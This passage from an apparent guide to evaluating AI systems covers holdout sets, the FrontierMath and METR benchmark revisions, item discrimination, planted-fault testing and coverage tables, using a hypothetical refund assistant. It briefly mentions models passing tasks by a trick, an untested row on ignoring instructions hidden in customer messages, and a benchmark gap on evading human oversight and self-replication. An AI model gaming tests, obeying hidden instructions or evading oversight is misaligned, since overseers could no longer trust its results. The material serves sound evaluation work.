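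The behaviour can still enter the next holdout through a different case. A colleague who has seen neither the conversation nor the fix gets a short description, such as "partial returns from multi-buy offers", and writes a new request with its own criteria. Changing the names and prices in the original would not be enough, because a rule fitted to the original would probably work on the copy too. If a developer studies a failed holdout case, that case moves to the development set when the next version comes out, and somebody independent writes a replacement.

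These new cases should not displace the others. If a holdout grew only from past failures, awkward requests would make up a far larger share of it than of what customers send, and its pass rate would be a poor measure of ordinary service.

Some advice seems to contradict freezing a test set. Anthropic calls an evaluation suite a "living artifact" that needs continual attention and a clear owner, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Lee and Kahng (2026) go further in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, arguing that the separation between test data and prompt writing dates from a time when changing a model was slow and expensive. Developers can now rewrite a prompt in seconds, and the five practitioners Lee and Kahng interviewed described a constant stream of unforeseen cases.

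One system lets a developer build the test set and revise the prompt together. It proposes user inputs that the current prompt may handle badly and shows how the model responds. The developer marks the wrong responses and briefly explains what is wrong. The system then generates similar inputs for the developer to label, helps revise the prompt and compares the model's responses before and after. All the labelled cases stay in the set. In a study with 16 participants, people who used the system wrote more detailed instructions and built larger test sets than they did with a baseline tool. The model's behaviour also came closer to what they intended.

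This is good evidence for a better way to write prompts. But the resulting set is a development set, because every case in it may have shaped the prompt. Its pass rate could even be too low, because the system searched for inputs likely to cause failures.

The refund team can follow both kinds of advice by letting the development set change every day and changing the holdout only with each new numbered version. Freezing the holdout does not delay repairs to the assistant, but the team cannot score multi-buy returns on the holdout until the next version.

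### FrontierMath's second version

Epoch AI warned readers a month before it replaced its scores. On 11 May 2026 it announced on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after people had checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the final count, from the release of 12 June:

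| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

In all, the update changed or removed 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the models ranked in a similar order on the new version, but all scored higher. One would expect this if the old version had been marking correct answers wrong.

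Epoch AI also ran some notable older models on the new version (see its posts in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*). Readers need those scores to judge a new result, such as Claude Fable 5's 87% on Tiers 1–3 of v2.

The change log links to the first version, so the old figures remain available. They may be the only figures for models outside the selection. Outsiders can't check most of the corrections, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems.

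### METR's two revisions

METR changed both its tasks and its software in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, with 73 added, 15 removed and 53 updated. METR removed or updated most of these tasks because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was faulty or a model could pass them by a trick. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest.

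METR published old and new estimates side by side. These are some of them, in minutes:

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The weakest models' scores fell and the stronger models' scores rose, so no single conversion factor would turn old scores into new ones. A team that rescores only its latest system would miss this, which is a good reason to include weak systems in the overlap. The time horizon of leading models since 2023 had also doubled faster on the new suite, every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Part of the apparent acceleration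 may therefore come from the change in tasks.

Readers could check claims about progress against both series. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* concluded from the update that growth was about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which also works out to about tenfold a year.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the test software, and others had never been close to the best models. For the models from before 2023, METR had to join the old estimates to the new series.

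On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, and the estimates changed although no task or test run had. For each model, METR fits a curve to its results. In this curve, the probability p of completing a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The old procedure penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, most of the data come from tasks shorter than its horizon, and a flatter curve through those data reaches 50% at a longer task length.

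As a simplified example, suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. The formula gives a time horizon of h = 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, which is 8 hours if β is 1 and 11.3 hours if β is 0.8. Because the same success rate can produce quite different time horizons, the formula for turning results into a score should be frozen too.

Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives both formulas and compares the old and corrected values for every model. METR also recorded the correction in the dated log on its results page. Its analysis code and data are public, so outsiders can recalculate the estimates.

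One weakness in METR's record-keeping is that it kept the label "Time Horizon 1.1" on the results page after the correction, so a table from January and a chart from April can carry the same version name but show different values. With a new number, such as 1.1.1, people who never read the log could have seen the difference.

### When to retire a holdout

Corrections keep a test set usable for a while, but some problems, most clearly leakage, require a new one. If one case becomes known, the team can withdraw it in the next version. But if a developer has opened the full report, or a model's training data may contain the whole file, the team has to replace every case. A reserve like the one for NitiBench+ makes this easier.

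Heavy reuse is harder to notice because no single event marks it. The team can set a limit in advance on how many times it will consult the holdout, and log each use. REUSE would certify only about one improvement on the refund team's 60 cases. A team that accepts weaker evidence can use a holdout for longer, but should still set the limit before it has a favourite version.

A holdout also becomes less useful when systems come close to the highest possible score. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the suite it had expanded in January as nearly saturated. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to put an upper bound on its ability. The estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. It also depended heavily on a handful of tasks, and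 fell to about 7 hours when METR counted only its private tasks.

In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November it published a further update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

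The refund team should run its current assistant and a few earlier versions on the new holdout before it stops using the old one. To run those versions, it needs to save their prompts, tools and settings. If the assistant runs on a hosted model, the team also has to finish these runs before the provider withdraws that model, because nobody can produce the missing scores afterwards.

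## Test cases that every system passes or every system fails

Every version of the refund assistant passes the same 24 of the 60 holdout cases and fails the same 6. A case that every system passes creates false coverage if the team counts it as a test of a behaviour but a system without that behaviour would also pass it. The team can keep a case without creating false coverage if it has seen a known-bad system fail it and labels it as a regression case, meant to show when a later version breaks something. Good systems pass both kinds of case, so the team has to check the cases with a known-bad system.

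### Measuring what a case separates

The simplest measure counts pairs of systems. If k of m systems pass a case, each of those k did better on it than each of the m − k that failed. The case therefore separates

k(m − k)

pairs, out of m(m − 1)/2 in all. The count is zero if every system gets the same result, and highest if half of them pass. With only versions A and B to compare, it is one for the 12 cases on which they differ and zero for the other 48.

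Pair separation does not show whether the better systems are the ones that pass. Test designers check this with the item-rest correlation, which is the correlation across systems between the result on one case and the score on the other cases. They leave the case out of the score because it would otherwise correlate with itself.

Suppose the refund team takes seven cases and five early versions of the assistant (1 is a pass, 0 a fail):

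| Case | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | Pairs separated (of 10) | Item-rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unworn shirt, back within a week | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| 2. Refund split between two cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 3. Discount code on part of an order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.87 |
| 4. Gift returned without a receipt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.46 |
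| 5. Wrong size delivered | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 6. Price changed since purchase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.41 |
| 7. Parcel damaged by the courier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −0.58 |

Cases 3 and 7 separate equally many pairs, but the weaker versions tend to pass case 7. On the other six cases, the five versions score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. V1 and V3, which pass case 7, average 2, and the three that fail it average 3.7. If x is a version's result on the case and s its score on the rest, the correlation is

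r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(s − s̄)²) = −2/√(1.2 × 10) = −0.58

For cases 1 and 2, x never varies, so the formula divides by zero. With five versions, one changed result can greatly alter a correlation, so these figures are only an illustration.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies the measure to 66 language models on 567 questions from MMLU. The correlation was 0.84 for one question and near zero or negative for two others. Some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on those two. A low value may mean that the question is ambiguous, that the answer key is wrong, or that an irrelevant clue gives the answer away. It may also mean that the question tests a skill that few other questions test, which is not a flaw. If only one holdout case is about gifts without receipts, its results may correlate only weakly with those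 of the other 59.

A case can have good values on both measures and still not test the right thing. The same paper examines 1,000 puzzles meant to test simple deduction, in which the system must work out which animal a character fears. The puzzles fell into three groups according to how models did on them, and the groups largely matched the answers. For example, all 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one group. Models seem to have differed not only in how well they reasoned but also in which animals they tended to name.

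### How many cases separate anything

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) analyzes twelve models' results on a 406-item test of Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 items correctly and all twelve missed another 5, so 148 items (36.5%) did not distinguish between any of the models.

| Models that passed the item | Items | Pairs each item separates (of 66) | Share of all separation |
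|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 11 | 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 20 to 27 | 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 27 to 36 | 69% |

A third of the items accounted for more than two thirds of the separation between systems. Pall had built the test to cover a field of regulation, and concludes that covering a field and telling systems apart are different aims, so expert work toward one does not achieve the other.

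The count also depends on the grader. These figures come from strict matching against a reference answer, which can mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unexpected. When a model judge graded the same answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from tenth place to first. Some of the separation between models may therefore reflect how they write their answers rather than what they know about regulation.

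Other recent tests have a similar share of easy cases. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, checked 23,250 questions about pictures from 18 public benchmarks. They had twelve models answer each question eight times, and the average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the questions. This standard is looser than Pall's, since a question can meet it even if one weak model usually fails.

Iterate.ai, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, built a test of 128 office tasks in seven suites. *IB²*, the report on this test (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), calls a suite saturated if the six best systems have a median score of at least 90 out of 100 and at least four of them reach 90. Four suites met this definition: tool use, reading scanned pages, reading ordinary PDFs, and single-sheet spreadsheets. The scanned-page suite had cost the most to build and separated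 the best systems least. The number of saturated suites falls to three if the definition uses the best five or seven systems instead of six.

Only two suites, on database queries and multi-sheet spreadsheets, clearly separated the top six systems. The remaining suite, on charts, hardly separated the best systems, which all scored between 79 and 87, but they had not solved it either. Stenstrom and colleagues suspect that its checks do not measure what they were meant to.

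People who write test cases are poor at predicting which ones will distinguish between systems. Pall labelled items easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps, but only three of the twelve models did steadily worse as the labelled difficulty increased. Stenstrom and colleagues placed 93.8% of their tasks in the two highest difficulty classes.

Test cases that cannot separate the best systems may still help identify a bad one. On the tool-use suite, the top six systems had a median score of 96.9, while a system built on GLM-5.2 scored 5.0. On 17 of the 18 tasks, it put its answer in the required data format but added ordinary text around it, which the rules did not allow. This error would matter to a business whose software expects only the formatted data.

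Whether a case separates systems therefore depends partly on which systems took it. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) builds and repairs grading criteria by comparing many attempts at a task, and it deliberately varies the models and the amount of reasoning they are allowed. If all the attempts are strong, or all are weak, most criteria get the same verdict every time and reveal little. The refund team's versions are a narrow sample because the same people built them all, each time trying to make a good assistant. To learn what its 24 easy cases can detect, the team needs to run them on some bad assistants too.

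### Running the cases without the component

The easiest way to make a bad assistant is to remove something from a good one. The Agent Skills testing guide recommends doing this with skills, which are packages of instructions and files that an AI agent can load for a particular kind of task. A developer runs every test case with and without the skill, then compares the results check by check.

| With the component | Without it | What the result suggests |
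|---|---|---|
| pass | fail | the case detects the component |
| pass | pass | the case does not test the component, or the system does not need it |
| fail | fail | the case is too hard or faulty |
| fail | pass | the component does harm here |

Yuan and colleagues similarly gave five models the text of each question without its image, eight times per question. The models answered correctly 66.7% of the time on AI2D, a set of questions about scientific diagrams, and 51.2% of the time on MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Many questions in both sets therefore count toward a model's score for image understanding without requiring any.

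An even simpler bad system gives the same answer every time. In one part of Pall's test, models judge whether two passages of regulation contradict each other, and the right answer is "No" for 53 of the 62 pairs. A program that always answers "No" would score 85.5% without reading the passages. The twelve models averaged 91.5%, and two of them scored lower than that program would. The average is therefore weak evidence of skill at finding contradictions.

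### The ten fraud cases

Fraud is one of the refund team's six categories, and every version of the assistant passes all ten fraud cases. The assistant has a fraud-check tool that looks up the customer's past refunds and flags suspicious patterns, such as four parcels reported missing in a month. Each fraud case describes a customer with a record like that, and the only criterion is that the assistant pays no refund.

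The colleague who keeps the holdout set reruns version B with the fraud check removed, and it still passes all ten cases. In the transcripts, the assistant refuses each refund for another reason and never needs to consider fraud. In seven cases the customer asks for a refund after the 30-day return window has closed, and in the other three the amount exceeds the €100 that the assistant may refund without a manager's approval.

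The fraud category is therefore false coverage. Its ten passes contribute almost 17 of the 75 points in version B's score, and a reader of the category results would think the assistant handles fraud perfectly. It may be good at spotting fraud, but these cases provide no evidence of it.

The same result could also have occurred if the language model recognised suspicious records without the tool, in which case the cases would be sound and the tool unnecessary. The transcripts rule that out here. When transcripts are unclear, the keeper can write a few requests that are plainly fraudulent but otherwise in order, and check whether the stripped-down assistant pays them.

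The next version of the holdout also needs requests of that kind. For example, a customer with four missing parcels in a month reports a fifth, within 30 days and for €40, so only the fraud check would block the refund. Anthropic advises testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, because a one-sided test rewards a system for overdoing it. Each new fraud case should therefore be paired with one in which a customer with a clean record makes the same request and should get the refund. An assistant without the fraud check will fail the fraud cases, and one that refuses everybody will fail the paired cases. Until the new cases are in use, the team should record fraud detection as untested.

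The run did not bias the scores of A or B, because the keeper used it only to examine the cases and did not show the developers the transcripts.

### Planted faults

Real faults are often smaller than the removal of a whole component. Software engineers use mutation testing to check systematically whether tests catch these smaller faults. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a "less than" turned into "less than or equal to", and runs the program's tests on every copy. The share of changed copies that fail at least one test shows how well the tests find faults.

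Engineers developed this method partly because code coverage, the more common measure, can mislead. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, and a test can execute a line without checking what it does. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and measured each set's coverage and the share of planted faults it found. Larger sets had higher coverage and found more faults, but among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate.

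"Ten holdout cases in each of six categories" is a statement much like code coverage. It shows which topics the cases touch, but not whether an assistant that gets a topic wrong would fail. Suppose the keeper plants five faults in version B, one at a time, and counts the cases that change from pass to fail:

| Planted fault | Cases that now fail |
|---|---|
| no fraud check | 0 |
| no 30-day return window | 4 |
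| no identity check | 5 |
| approval limit of €1,000 instead of €100 | 0 |
| refunds leave out postage | 6 |

The holdout detects three of the five. It misses the higher approval limit because the only requests above €100 are the three in the fraud category, where the fraud check still blocks the payment. Two rules forbid the refund in each of those cases, so the assistant can lose either one and still pass. A case tests a rule on its own only if breaking that rule alone changes the result.

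The method transfers imperfectly to language models. An ordinary program usually gives the same result each time, so one failed test is enough to show that the tests detected the change. An assistant that passes a case 90% of the time will sometimes fail it even without a planted fault, so the keeper should run the faulty and normal versions several times each. Those runs cost money, so a team can test only a handful of faults, while a mutation tool makes thousands. The team should choose faults that would do serious harm or that have occurred before.

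Planted faults show that a case can fail a bad system. To check that a good system can pass, evaluators can use a reference solution, an output that somebody has written or checked by hand and that meets every criterion. Anthropic recommends one for every case, because it proves that the task is possible and that the graders accept a correct answer. If the reference solution passes and a relevant faulty system fails, the case can distinguish a correct output from a faulty one, even if every current system passes it or every one fails it.

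### Cases that every system fails

A case that every system fails may be hard or broken, and there is some disagreement about which is more likely. Anthropic says that if a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred attempts, the task is usually at fault. Yuan and colleagues had twelve models answer each question eight times, for 96 attempts per question. No model correctly answered 695 of the questions, and they confirmed faults in 27.8% of these, or about 193.

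The difference is probably due partly to the kind of task. Anthropic describes tasks that teams write for their own agents, where a missing file path in the instructions can make success impossible. The picture questions came from published benchmarks, some designed to be too hard for current models. Reviewers may also have missed some faults. Even so, a team that deleted every question that every system failed might have thrown out about 500 sound ones.

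When systems fail a question, their wrong answers help to show whether it is faulty or just hard. If most systems give the same wrong answer, the reference answer may be wrong. If their answers are scattered, the question may be ambiguous or simply hard. If the grader often finds no answer in the output, the problem may be the format. Yuan and colleagues used rules like these to flag 5,477 questions. They then had five models judge each question twice, the second time after seeing one another's verdicts, and people checked those that at least three models considered faulty. They removed 1,569 questions.

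Agreement among systems is a reason to recheck a case, but it does not prove the case wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues revised some spreadsheet-grading criteria after comparing attempts by three families of models. In a sample of 19 revised tasks, reviewing agents found that the official reference solution was wrong in 11. They also judged that four of the revisions made the criteria worse, and at least one revision in the study accepted a mistake that all three models had made.

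For each of the refund team's six failures, a person should try to write a reference solution using only the information and tools that the assistant has. Suppose this works for four of them, and two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an output, which is Anthropic's further test. These four cases are hard and worth keeping, because a better version of the assistant may one day pass them. In the other two, the customer wants a refund split between two cards, but the mock payment system accepts only one card per refund. No assistant could pass these cases, so the team should mark them and correct or withdraw them in the next version of the test set. If the grader rejects a sound reference solution, the grader is at fault, and correcting it takes more care.

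### Whether to delete cases that separate nothing

The Agent Skills guide advises developers to remove or replace checks that pass both with and without the skill, because they raise the pass rate without showing that the skill helps. This is sensible for the set that developers work with every day, but it has several drawbacks when applied to a holdout and to every case that all current systems pass.

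Deleting cases that every system passes or every system fails makes differences look larger without providing more evidence. If the refund team deleted the 30 cases on which its versions never differ, version A would pass 15 of the remaining 30 and version B would pass 21. B's lead would double from 10 points to 20, but the standard error of the lead would nearly double too, from 5.7 points to 11.1, so the lead would still be about 1.8 standard errors.

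Removing these cases also changes what the average score means. In MMGist, Yuan and colleagues deleted 9,465 questions that models could often answer without the picture, 4,954 that nearly all models got right, and 1,569 that were faulty. On the remaining 7,262 questions, 27 models ranked in almost the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.98, although GPT-5 fell from fifth to eighth. The average score dropped by 20.3 points. For a buyer who wants to know how often a model will answer an ordinary question correctly, the new average is too low, because it leaves out most of the easy questions.

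Yuan and colleagues also report that the smaller set discriminates 78% better. They measure this by dividing the standard deviation of the models' scores by their mean, so a lower mean also raises the figure. The standard deviation alone rose by about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points. The clearest gain is in computing time. One run of a mid-sized model on all 18 benchmarks took 775 GPU hours, and the smaller set has 69% fewer questions.

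Deleting holdout cases because of their results is a use of the holdout, and it can bias the scores. Suppose 20 cases each have a true pass rate of 90%, and the team runs five equally good versions once on each. All five versions will pass about 12 of the cases by luck, and the team deletes those. On the 8 that remain, the five versions average only 76%, because every failure is still there. A sixth version, no better than the others, will pass about 90% of them and seem to have improved by 14 points.

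Stenstrom and colleagues kept every task and weight in their saturated suites for the published comparison, reasoning that changing them after seeing the results would invalidate it. They put off any strengthening or reweighting until the next version. They had also set aside about 30% of each suite to check for saturation on unseen tasks, but they used up that reserve in the same round of testing, so they cannot confirm the saturation on new tasks.

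The most serious risk is that the team deletes cases that would catch later failures. Any competent refund assistant verifies the customer's identity, so every version passes the cases that test this. If the team deletes them, a later version that stops asking for identification will lose no points. Hasanbeig and colleagues likewise treat a constant verdict as a reason to examine a grading criterion, not as proof that it is faulty, since every attempt may rightly satisfy a safety requirement.

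It is better to relabel a case than to delete it if a relevant faulty system fails it and the behaviour still matters. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which a system should pass nearly every time. As a system improves, capability tests can "graduate" to regression tests, which measure whether the system still does something reliably rather than whether it can do it at all. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs the two as separate suites.

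The refund team can relabel without altering the holdout, since a label changes neither the cases nor the grading. Of its 24 easy cases, the ten on fraud do not qualify, because the assistant without a fraud check passes them. Suppose a relevant fault makes the assistant fail each of the other 14. The team can then report those 14 on a line of their own:

| | Version B | A later version |
|---|---|---|
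| Regression cases | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Fraud cases (do not test the fraud check) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cases where results vary | 21 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Cases no version had passed | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Total | 45 of 60 | 46 of 60 |

The later version has the better total, but it failed two cases that every earlier version passed. The keeper should rerun those two cases, and if the failures recur, the team should find the cause before releasing this version.

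The team should still delete a case if nobody can pass or repair it, if it duplicates another, or if it concerns something the product no longer does. If the only objection to the regression cases is their cost, the team can keep them and run them just before a release instead of in every comparison.

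## Recording what a test set does not cover

Ten of Version B's 45 passes are on fraud cases that the assistant can pass without checking for fraud. The holdout also has no cases on returns from multi-buy offers, although the assistant has already refunded too much on one such return. A reader who sees only "75%" won't know about either gap. The team can document both by listing what the assistant should do and recording what the cases show about each item.

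### Five states behind one pass rate

| State | What the team knows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and passing | cases that can detect a fault have found none | keep the cases as regression cases |
| Tested and failing | a sound case shows that the assistant gets this wrong | fix the assistant or restrict its use |
| Tested by cases that detect nothing | nothing, although the report shows results | write better cases |
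| Tested but unreliable | the assistant gets the same case right on some attempts and wrong on others | measure how often, and look for the cause |
| Not tested | nothing | write cases, or record the gap |

If the test cases for a behaviour cannot detect failures, that behaviour is just as unknown as one with no test cases. The gap is also easier to overlook, because the report shows passes where it should show a blank.

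Unreliable behaviour shows up only in repeated runs. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who tested 14 AI models point out that two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. One version of the refund assistant might pass the same 45 of 60 cases every time, while another passes each case three times out of four. Both score about 75%. The team can keep the first version away from the requests it gets wrong, but can't do the same for the second, which may get any request wrong.

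The Princeton researchers ran each task five times. If the assistant passes a case 75% of the time, it has a 24% chance of passing all five runs, so five runs will usually reveal the problem. If it passes the case 90% of the time, that chance rises to 59%, and five runs will miss the problem more often than not.

### Building a coverage table

A coverage table lists the behaviours that matter in use and the cases that test each one. The team can build it in five steps:

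1. List the intended uses, and break each into things the assistant must do or must refuse to do.
2. Add known types of failure, taken from complaints, past incidents, security reviews and the law.
3. Add conditions that could change the result, such as the customer's language.
4. Assign the existing cases to these rows. Count a case only if a relevant faulty system fails it and a correct output passes it.
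5. Give each row a state.

Part of the refund team's table might look like this:

| Behaviour | Where the row came from | Cases that detect a fault | State for version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses returns after 30 days | returns policy | 4 | tested and passing |
| Checks identity before paying | returns policy | 5 | tested and passing |
| Includes postage in the refund | consumer law | 6 | unreliable: 26 of 30 runs pass |
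| Refunds in the currency the customer paid | list of countries served | 4 | tested and failing |
| Blocks refunds that the fraud check flags | past losses | 0 (10 on the topic) | cases detect nothing |
| Asks a manager about refunds above €100 | returns policy | 0 (3 on the topic) | cases detect nothing |
| Splits a refund between two cards | complaints | 0 (2 on the topic) | cases detect nothing |
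| Handles partial returns from multi-buy offers | failure after release | 0 | not tested |
| Ignores instructions hidden in a customer's message | security review | 0 | not tested |
| Treats customers alike whatever their names suggest about their origin | discrimination law | 0 | not tested |

The two split-refund cases detect nothing because no assistant can pass them with the current mock payment system.

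The table's rows have to come from a source other than the existing cases. If the team had made the rows by sorting its 60 cases into groups, every row would contain at least one case, and the table would show complete coverage no matter what was missing. "Ten cases in each of six categories" looked thorough because the categories had been made this way.

El Filali and Bedar place risk assessment before evaluation: a team first identifies the possible harms and decides which are acceptable, then tests whether the failures occur. A team that starts from its test cases has skipped the risk assessment.

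The gaps are also unlikely to be random. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards things a machine can easily score. The refund team can check an amount with one line of code but needs hundreds of paired requests to check for unequal treatment, so its test set will tend to have many cases on amounts and none on unequal treatment.

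Public benchmarks seem to have a similar gap. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These abilities are central to the fear that people could lose control of an AI system. Sorting the questions by topic would not have revealed the gap, because a topic with no questions never appears. The analysts needed a list of dangerous abilities that did not come from the benchmarks themselves.

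The US National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) used civil rights law to identify a gap in existing benchmarks. It tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards or away from certain areas based on race. NFHA and 17 other organisations argue in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that existing benchmarks were not designed to detect such discrimination. A model may do well on them because they leave out much of the unfair behaviour it could show. NFHA also needed people to read the raw results, because its automated scoring had missed invented facts and faulty prompt templates.

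NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, instead of starting from existing tests.

No table of gaps will be complete. The team can estimate how much it has missed by checking whether each failure after release fits an existing row. If 5 of the last 20 failures didn't fit any row, the table probably leaves out many other gaps too.

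### How little a few passes rule out

Even the rows marked "tested and passing" may rest on very little evidence. Suppose the assistant gets a certain kind of request wrong with probability q. The probability that it passes n independent cases of that kind is (1 − q)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce n passes in a row 5% of the time is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all ten cases in a test set, the team can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 26%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10). For larger sets with no failures, 3/n is a good approximation of this upper limit, where n is the number of cases.

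| Cases, all passed | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Five cases test the identity check, so version B could pass them all and still skip the check for up to 45% of customers. A rate that high isn't necessarily likely. If ordinary code enforces the check before any payment, that code, rather than the five passes, gives the team good reason to expect a much lower rate.

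The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample of real requests of that kind. Hand-written cases rarely are, so the bound is only a guide. Running the same ten cases three times shows how consistently the assistant handles those requests, but they still count as ten cases, not 30, because the repeats don't test any of the other requests that customers might send.

The formula doesn't apply to the ten fraud cases because none of them tests the fraud check. With zero relevant cases, the failure rate could be anything up to 100%.

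### Writing a gap entry

For each important row that the cases don't test, the team should write an entry that somebody can act on. The entry for the fraud cases could read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The assistant refuses a refund, or passes it to a person, when the fraud check flags the customer and the request is otherwise in order. |
| Why it is untested | All ten fraud cases in holdout v1 also break another rule: seven come after the 30-day window and three exceed €100. Version B passes all ten without its fraud check. |
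| Possible harm | Flagged customers make about 40 requests a month. At up to €100 each, the retailer could lose €4,000 a month. |
| Interim protection | The payment system holds every refund to a flagged customer, and every refund above €100, until a person approves it. |
| Owner | The head of payments, by name |
| Review date | 1 December, or the next release if that comes first |
| Evidence that would close it | 30 new fraud cases that an assistant without the fraud check fails, 30 matching requests from customers with clean records, a correct output that passes each case, and results from five runs of the current version |

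The estimate of €4,000 is based on the assistant never paying more than €100 without approval. The coverage table shows that the holdout doesn't test that rule either, so the entry specifies that the payment system enforces the limit. Interim protection is of little use if it depends on other untested behaviour by the assistant.

The team can close a coverage gap even if the assistant fails the new cases, because the team now knows how the assistant behaves. The entry moves to "tested and failing", and the team has to decide whether to release a system with that fault. If closing the gap required a pass, people would have a reason to write easy cases.

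For the same reason, adding a case that every current version passes doesn't close a gap by itself. Suppose a colleague adds an eleventh fraud case, in which a customer with a suspicious record asks for a refund on day 45. Every version refuses because the return window has closed. B's score rises from 75.0% to 75.4%, but the team knows no more than before about how the versions handle fraud.

Tests can stay in use after they have lost much of their value in this way. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* gives the example of RealToxicityPrompts, a test for offensive output. By 2023 it could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but it was still widely used after 2024.

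Software developers sometimes keep similar lists. *Known Limitations*, one developer's page about an AI agent project, lists each risk with a workaround, the current status and the planned fix. One entry describes a nightly speed check that passes when it has no measurements, so a new version can seem fast enough when nobody has timed it. The planned fix is to require a minimum number of measurements. A coverage table needs the same rule, so that a row without evidence never counts as a pass.

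### Recording gaps in executable tests

A document can easily fall out of date, whereas a mark inside the test suite takes effect every time the tests run. *How to use skip and xfail*, a guide to the widely used Python testing tool pytest, describes two marks for tests that don't currently succeed. pytest doesn't run a test marked "skip". It does run a test marked "xfail", short for expected failure, and reports the failure separately without failing the whole suite.

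If the test unexpectedly passes, pytest reports an "xpass". By default this doesn't fail the suite either. In *How and why I use pytest's xfail*, Ganssle (2021) observes that few people will notice an xpass among hundreds of results, and therefore recommends the strict setting, which makes an unexpected pass fail the suite. Somebody then has to investigate and remove the mark, after which the test works as an ordinary regression test.

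Suppose the development set has its own case on foreign currency, and the assistant refunds 80 euros to a customer who paid 80 Swiss francs. The developers could mark the test like this:

```python
@pytest.mark.xfail(strict=True, raises=WrongCurrency,
                   reason="Known failure 7: pays francs as euros")
def test_refund_in_francs():
    check_refund(order="F-102", amount=80, currency="CHF")
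```

The "raises" setting specifies the error that the developers expect. Without it, the mark accepts failure for any reason. Ganssle illustrates the danger with a function that crashes on negative numbers and a test meant to confirm the repair. The test contains a mistyped variable name, so it keeps failing after somebody repairs the function, and the mark hides the mistake. In the refund example, if the test failed because the mock payment system was down, pytest would report an ordinary failure with "raises" set. Ganssle considers the setting imprecise, because a test can produce the expected type of error for the wrong reason.

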